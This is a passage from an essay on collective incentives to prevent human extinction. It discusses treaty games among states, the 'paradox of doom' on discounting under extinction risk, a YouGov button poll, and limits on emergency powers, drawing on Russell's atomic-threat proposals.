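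The states could sign a treaty that takes effect only if all ten join. Each would then be choosing between 6 and 0 and would have good reason to sign, provided the others could make it keep its word. However, the last state to sign could demand a reward. If the treaty needed only five members, each member would gain 1 and each outsider 5, so every state would want to be an outsider. A state with much more at stake might pay alone, as a large country might pay for a telescope that looks for dangerous asteroids.

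Other precautions work only if everyone takes part. If one careless laboratory could release a virus that would kill everyone, nine careful states cannot make themselves safe without the tenth. Suppose the precaution requires each state to contribute 4 units of resources and gives each state a benefit worth 10, but only if all ten contribute. A state that expects the other nine to contribute gains 6 by contributing and nothing by refusing. Assurance that the others will contribute therefore matters more to these states than a way to punish free riders.

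### The paradox of doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people may have too little incentive to prevent extinction even without free riding, because danger makes people impatient. Someone who may die next year has a reason to spend her money now. That reason is weaker if she cares about her descendants as much as herself, because they can enjoy what she saves. But extinction would leave no descendants to enjoy it.

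Let m be a person's yearly risk of dying while humanity survives, M the yearly risk of extinction, and b the birth rate. A selfish person gives benefits a year from now a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m) compared with benefits today. For someone who cares equally about everyone in her family line, the weight is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). If births replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and the weight is 1 − M. Having children can therefore make up for the risk of individual death, but not for the risk of extinction.

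If people think the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, a benefit a hundred years away has about 90 per cent of the weight of one today. If they come to think the risk is 1 per cent, the weight falls to about 37 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who learn extinction is more likely will become less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction.

They allow for an exception when people believe that a precaution will reduce the risk. This exception matters a great deal, since such precautions are meant to reduce the risk. On their assumptions, if the yearly risk stays constant at M, humanity can expect to last 1/M years, which is 100 years at 1 per cent and 10 years at 10 per cent. The gain from a precaution then depends on how it changes the yearly risk.

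| Precaution | Expected gain if the yearly risk is 1% | Expected gain if the yearly risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the risk for one year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Halves the risk permanently | 100 years | 10 years |
| Cuts the risk to 0.1% permanently | 900 years | 990 years |

When the danger is greater, halving the risk is worth much less, as the paradox suggests. But a safe year is worth the same, and a lasting solution is worth slightly more. People who learn that the danger is greater than they thought therefore have less reason to pay for some precautions, but more reason to pay for one that would nearly eliminate the danger.

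### Red and blue buttons

People may also disagree about how to save everyone because they have different expectations of how others will behave. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) asked American adults to imagine that everyone in the world must privately press a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If fewer than half do, only those who pressed red survive. In this version of the question, 64 per cent chose blue, 19 per cent chose red and 17 per cent were not sure.

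Someone who wants everyone to live could choose either button. If everyone pressed red, nobody would die, and red is the only button that can't kill the person who presses it. But in a vote of eight billion people, some are bound to press blue, out of kindness or by mistake, and they survive only if blue wins. The poll didn't ask for reasons, so some who chose red may have been thinking only of themselves.

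The answers are an encouraging sign that people are willing to take a risk for others, since blue would have won even if everyone who was unsure had pressed red. But the respondents risked nothing by choosing blue in a survey. YouGov asked a separate group the same question with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red, and 62 per cent chose yellow and 24 per cent purple. Among Republicans, 49 per cent chose blue but 63 per cent chose yellow. Chance may explain some of this gap, because the groups were small, but some Republicans may also have avoided blue because it is the colour of the Democratic Party.

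### What the preference can still justify

Even a conditional preference for survival gives people grounds to object when someone else puts all their lives at risk. If Tom could start his project alone, Ines would face a 20 per cent chance of death for a future she thinks is only slightly better than the one she would otherwise have. Like Russell's neutral countries, she could fairly demand a say in the decision.

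Giving everyone a veto over every risk would not work, because someone would refuse even the smallest one. Forbidding an action can also be dangerous, for example if people banned research on a vaccine they later needed. A veto is easiest to justify when an act is reckless, meaning that it adds a serious risk of extinction without reducing another risk or achieving anything people couldn't get more safely. Reviving an extinct and deadly virus to impress a rival country would be reckless in this sense.

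People can agree on firm prohibitions of this general kind. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83 per cent of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. They may have been thinking of the victims rather than the species, but such a rule would also remove one path to a wider war.

The preference also gives states a reason to share the cost of precautions. In the example of the ten states, a government that let the other nine pay would be taking a benefit it wanted without contributing. It could not excuse itself by saying its citizens didn't care whether humanity survived.

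Fair shares need not be equal. A poor state might value the whole programme at only 3, and would lose by paying 4. If it paid 2 and the other nine split the remaining 2, every state would still gain. States that created the danger might owe more, but that depends on a view about responsibility that doesn't follow from the preference for survival.

Governments may need special powers in an emergency, such as the power to close airports during an epidemic. But if people want humanity to survive only on condition that the future is not too terrible, their preference doesn't justify every power a government might want. The justification is especially weak for powers that a government could keep forever, since people might not consider a future under permanent tyranny worth having.

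Russell's record shows how an appeal to survival can go wrong. In the late 1940s he repeatedly proposed threatening the Soviet Union with atomic war if it refused international control of atomic energy, and he later said he would have been prepared to carry out the threat. On Lackey's reconstruction, Russell thought a small, one-sided war then would be better than an enormous one later. Russell believed the war might be quick, but in 1948 the United States had no more than fifty atomic bombs and often failed to get its bombers into the air during exercises. Lackey thinks such a war would have massacred innocent Russians and left the Red Army in control of Western Europe.

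People are more likely to catch mistakes like this if they can question what their governments tell them. In *The nature of liberal civilization*, a BBC conversation with Russell, Hook proposed that a liberal civilisation must have a free market of ideas. A government that closes newspapers to prevent panic also makes it harder for citizens to find out whether the danger is real and when it has passed. Emergency powers should therefore cover only what the danger requires and expire unless a legislature renews them, and people should remain free to argue that the emergency is over.
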